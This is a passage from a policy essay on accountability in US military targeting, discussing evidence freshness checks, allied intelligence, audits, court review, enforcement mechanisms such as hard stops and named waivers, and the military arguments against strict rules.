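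Each duty needs one responsible party within the government. The intelligence agency could be responsible for the label and its date, the command's intelligence director for the recent check, and the officer who approves the strike for acting on the result.

### Allies' data

In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosion spread into the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. An independent Dutch commission found in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American information and had too little of its own to judge the risk.

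An ally may also refuse to tell the United States the source or date of its evidence. American forces should then treat the evidence as undated, so that it can raise a doubt about a target but cannot pass a freshness check by itself. Coalition members often post a red-card holder at headquarters, an officer with the power to refuse a strike. That officer needs to know how old the evidence is to use the power well.

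The civilian-harm plan also called for commands to assess how well each ally prevents and responds to civilian deaths. The Pentagon's policy office did not finish the standards for these assessments until October 2024, a year after the first assessments were due and a few months before the programme began to collapse.

### Checks that become paperwork

A required check can become a form that people fill in without checking anything, as may have happened with surgical safety checklists. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after surgical teams began using a checklist. The Canadian province of Ontario later required hospitals to use checklists, and David Urbach and colleagues compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily have been chance.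 The studies differed in several ways, but many researchers suspect that some teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

The civilian-harm programme had a similar weakness. Offices reported their own progress in its tracking software, and an official in the policy office called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff says it verified what the commands reported, but the inspector general could not open the software to confirm this.

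Central Command's review of civilian deaths in Iran is also hard to judge from outside. In May, a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, whether it had looked into reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, and Cooper said it had not. Five days later, he told a House committee that the command had spent the weekend on the reports and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack, according to Just Security. He may be right, but a weekend is little time to review so many incidents, and outsiders cannot see how the command reached its conclusion.

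Auditors can detect checks that were signed off but not properly done by repeating some of them. If 5 per cent of approvals are badly flawed, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Repeating the two-hour freshness check and half-hour review for all 60 would take 150 hours, or roughly a month's work for one analyst. Audits could also deter careless signatures. If an officer signed 20 bad waivers, auditors who examined a random 6 per cent of all waivers would have about a 71 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones.

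### Why American courts rarely review targeting

American judges usually treat the choice of a military target as a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. An appeals court relied on this doctrine when it dismissed the Sudanese factory owners' case in 2010, and again in 2017 in a case about a 2012 drone strike in Yemen. The strike had killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and a relative who was a police officer. Their family asked the court to declare the strike unlawful, but the judges refused to second-guess it. In a separate opinion, Judge Janice Rogers Brown called congressional oversight "a joke", though she agreed that precedent required the court's decision.

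Secrecy can end a case even when a judge is willing to hear it. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, sued after surviving several airstrikes because he believed the United States had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a judge let part of the case continue because Kareem was a citizen with a right to due process. The government then said that answering the suit would reveal state secrets, and the judge dismissed the case in 2019. An appeals court later ruled that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the attacks.

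Congress could let foreign victims sue, but it has shown little interest in doing so, and judges would still be reluctant to rule on a commander's decision during a war. Courts are more comfortable with disputes about documents, and they regularly decide whether agencies have wrongly withheld records under the Freedom of Information Act, although they tend to defer to officials on national security. If a law required the Pentagon to publish the age of the evidence and any waiver after a mistaken strike, a newspaper could sue for that information without asking a judge to rule on the strike.

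### Who can enforce the rules?

| Means | Who acts | When | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Software, using limits that officials set | Before the strike | The target stays on hold | Officials can loosen the limits |
| Named waiver | An authorised officer | Before the strike | The officer must answer for a mistake | Pressure from superiors |
| Random audit | An inspector general | During planning or weeks later | Criticism, or referral for discipline | Auditors cannot order changes |
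| Contract terms | Pentagon buyers and testers | On delivery and after updates | Lower payment | Dependence on the supplier |
| Conditions on funding | Congress | Months later | An office loses money | Slow and political |
| Discipline | Commanders and military courts | Months or years later | From a reprimand to prison | Rare after mistaken strikes |
| Lawsuit | Victims and judges | Years later | Usually none | Courts dismiss most cases |

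A hard stop is the strongest of these enforcement methods because it works before anyone dies and does not depend on an officer remembering the rule. It needs named waivers for exceptions, and audits to check whether officers are abusing those waivers. The other methods matter mostly as reasons to take hard stops, waivers and audits seriously.

The president can fire inspectors general. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025, and installing a successor took most of that year. Congress should therefore give its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office, the same access to the logs, because the president alone cannot fire its head.

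Congress has more power over money, but that power is hard to use precisely. The Senate's defence bill restricts several officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). This puts pressure on senior officials without taking analysts away from their work. Providing money does not guarantee results. It is unclear whether the Pentagon spent the $11.6 million for civilian protection on that purpose.

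Discipline after past mistakes has been weak. The attack on the Kunduz hospital led only to administrative punishments, and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul led to none. As Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the United States called one a "tragic incident" and the other a "tragic mistake". Prosecutors would find it easier to prove that an officer signed a waiver without opening the evidence than that the officer failed to take "feasible precautions". But punishing every honest error would be unwise, because analysts would stop reporting their own.

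None of these means of enforcement would automatically halt similar attacks after a disaster. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon needs a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Stopping a whole campaign would be hard to justify if the enemy were still firing missiles. A narrower rule could suspend strikes on every target with the same fault, such as a lack of recent evidence that a building on the edge of a base is in military use, while other strikes continued.

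### The military case against strict rules

Caution can let a dangerous enemy escape. In May 1999, the month of the Belgrade embassy bombing, informants reported Osama bin Laden's movements around Kandahar for five days and nights. American officials did not order a strike, partly because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing civilians. The 9/11 Commission called this probably the best opportunity to hit him with cruise missiles before the attacks of 2001.

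A freshness rule would not have blocked that strike, because the reports were recent. But strict rules could make officers more hesitant. If they risk their careers by approving a bad target but risk nothing by delaying a good one, they will delay too many. Auditors should therefore count needless delays as well as mistaken approvals.

Rules can also endanger a military's own troops. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed American and Afghan forces near the village of Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. Officers at a nearby base refused many of the troops' requests for artillery, partly because of recent orders to avoid civilian casualties. Five Americans died. Investigators mainly blamed poor leadership at the base. The orders allowed for self-defence, but junior officers had applied them too strictly. Any hard stop should have a clear exemption for troops under attack, and staff should practise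 using it.

The hardest cases may come on the first day of a war. Delaying a strike on a headquarters by two days could lose the advantage of surprise, because the officers inside may have left by then. Commanders can reduce this risk by checking the data on such urgent targets first. If a freshness rule then delayed strikes on 50 of 1,000 targets, the other 950 strikes could go ahead on time, and most of the 50 would probably be less urgent.

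Supporters of faster targeting also worry about enemies who skip these checks. This concern is serious when two sides are racing to hit each other's missile launchers, because a slow review could get people killed. It is much weaker for fixed buildings, which analysts can check before the war begins. Speed is also worth less if the target is wrong. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste weapons and take staff away from their normal work. A Tomahawk costs roughly $2 million, and one that hits a school can't be used against a missile depot.

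Joseph Votel, the retired general who led Central Command during Trump's first term, told NPR (2025) that heavy civilian casualties "can actually undermine the mission". Some evidence from Afghanistan supports this. Luke Condra and colleagues estimated in 2010 that when NATO-led forces caused two civilian casualties in an incident, this led to about six more violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks. The effect may be smaller in an air war like the one in Iran, where angry residents have few American troops to attack. But a mistaken strike can still lose the United States the support of allies whose bases and airspace it needs.
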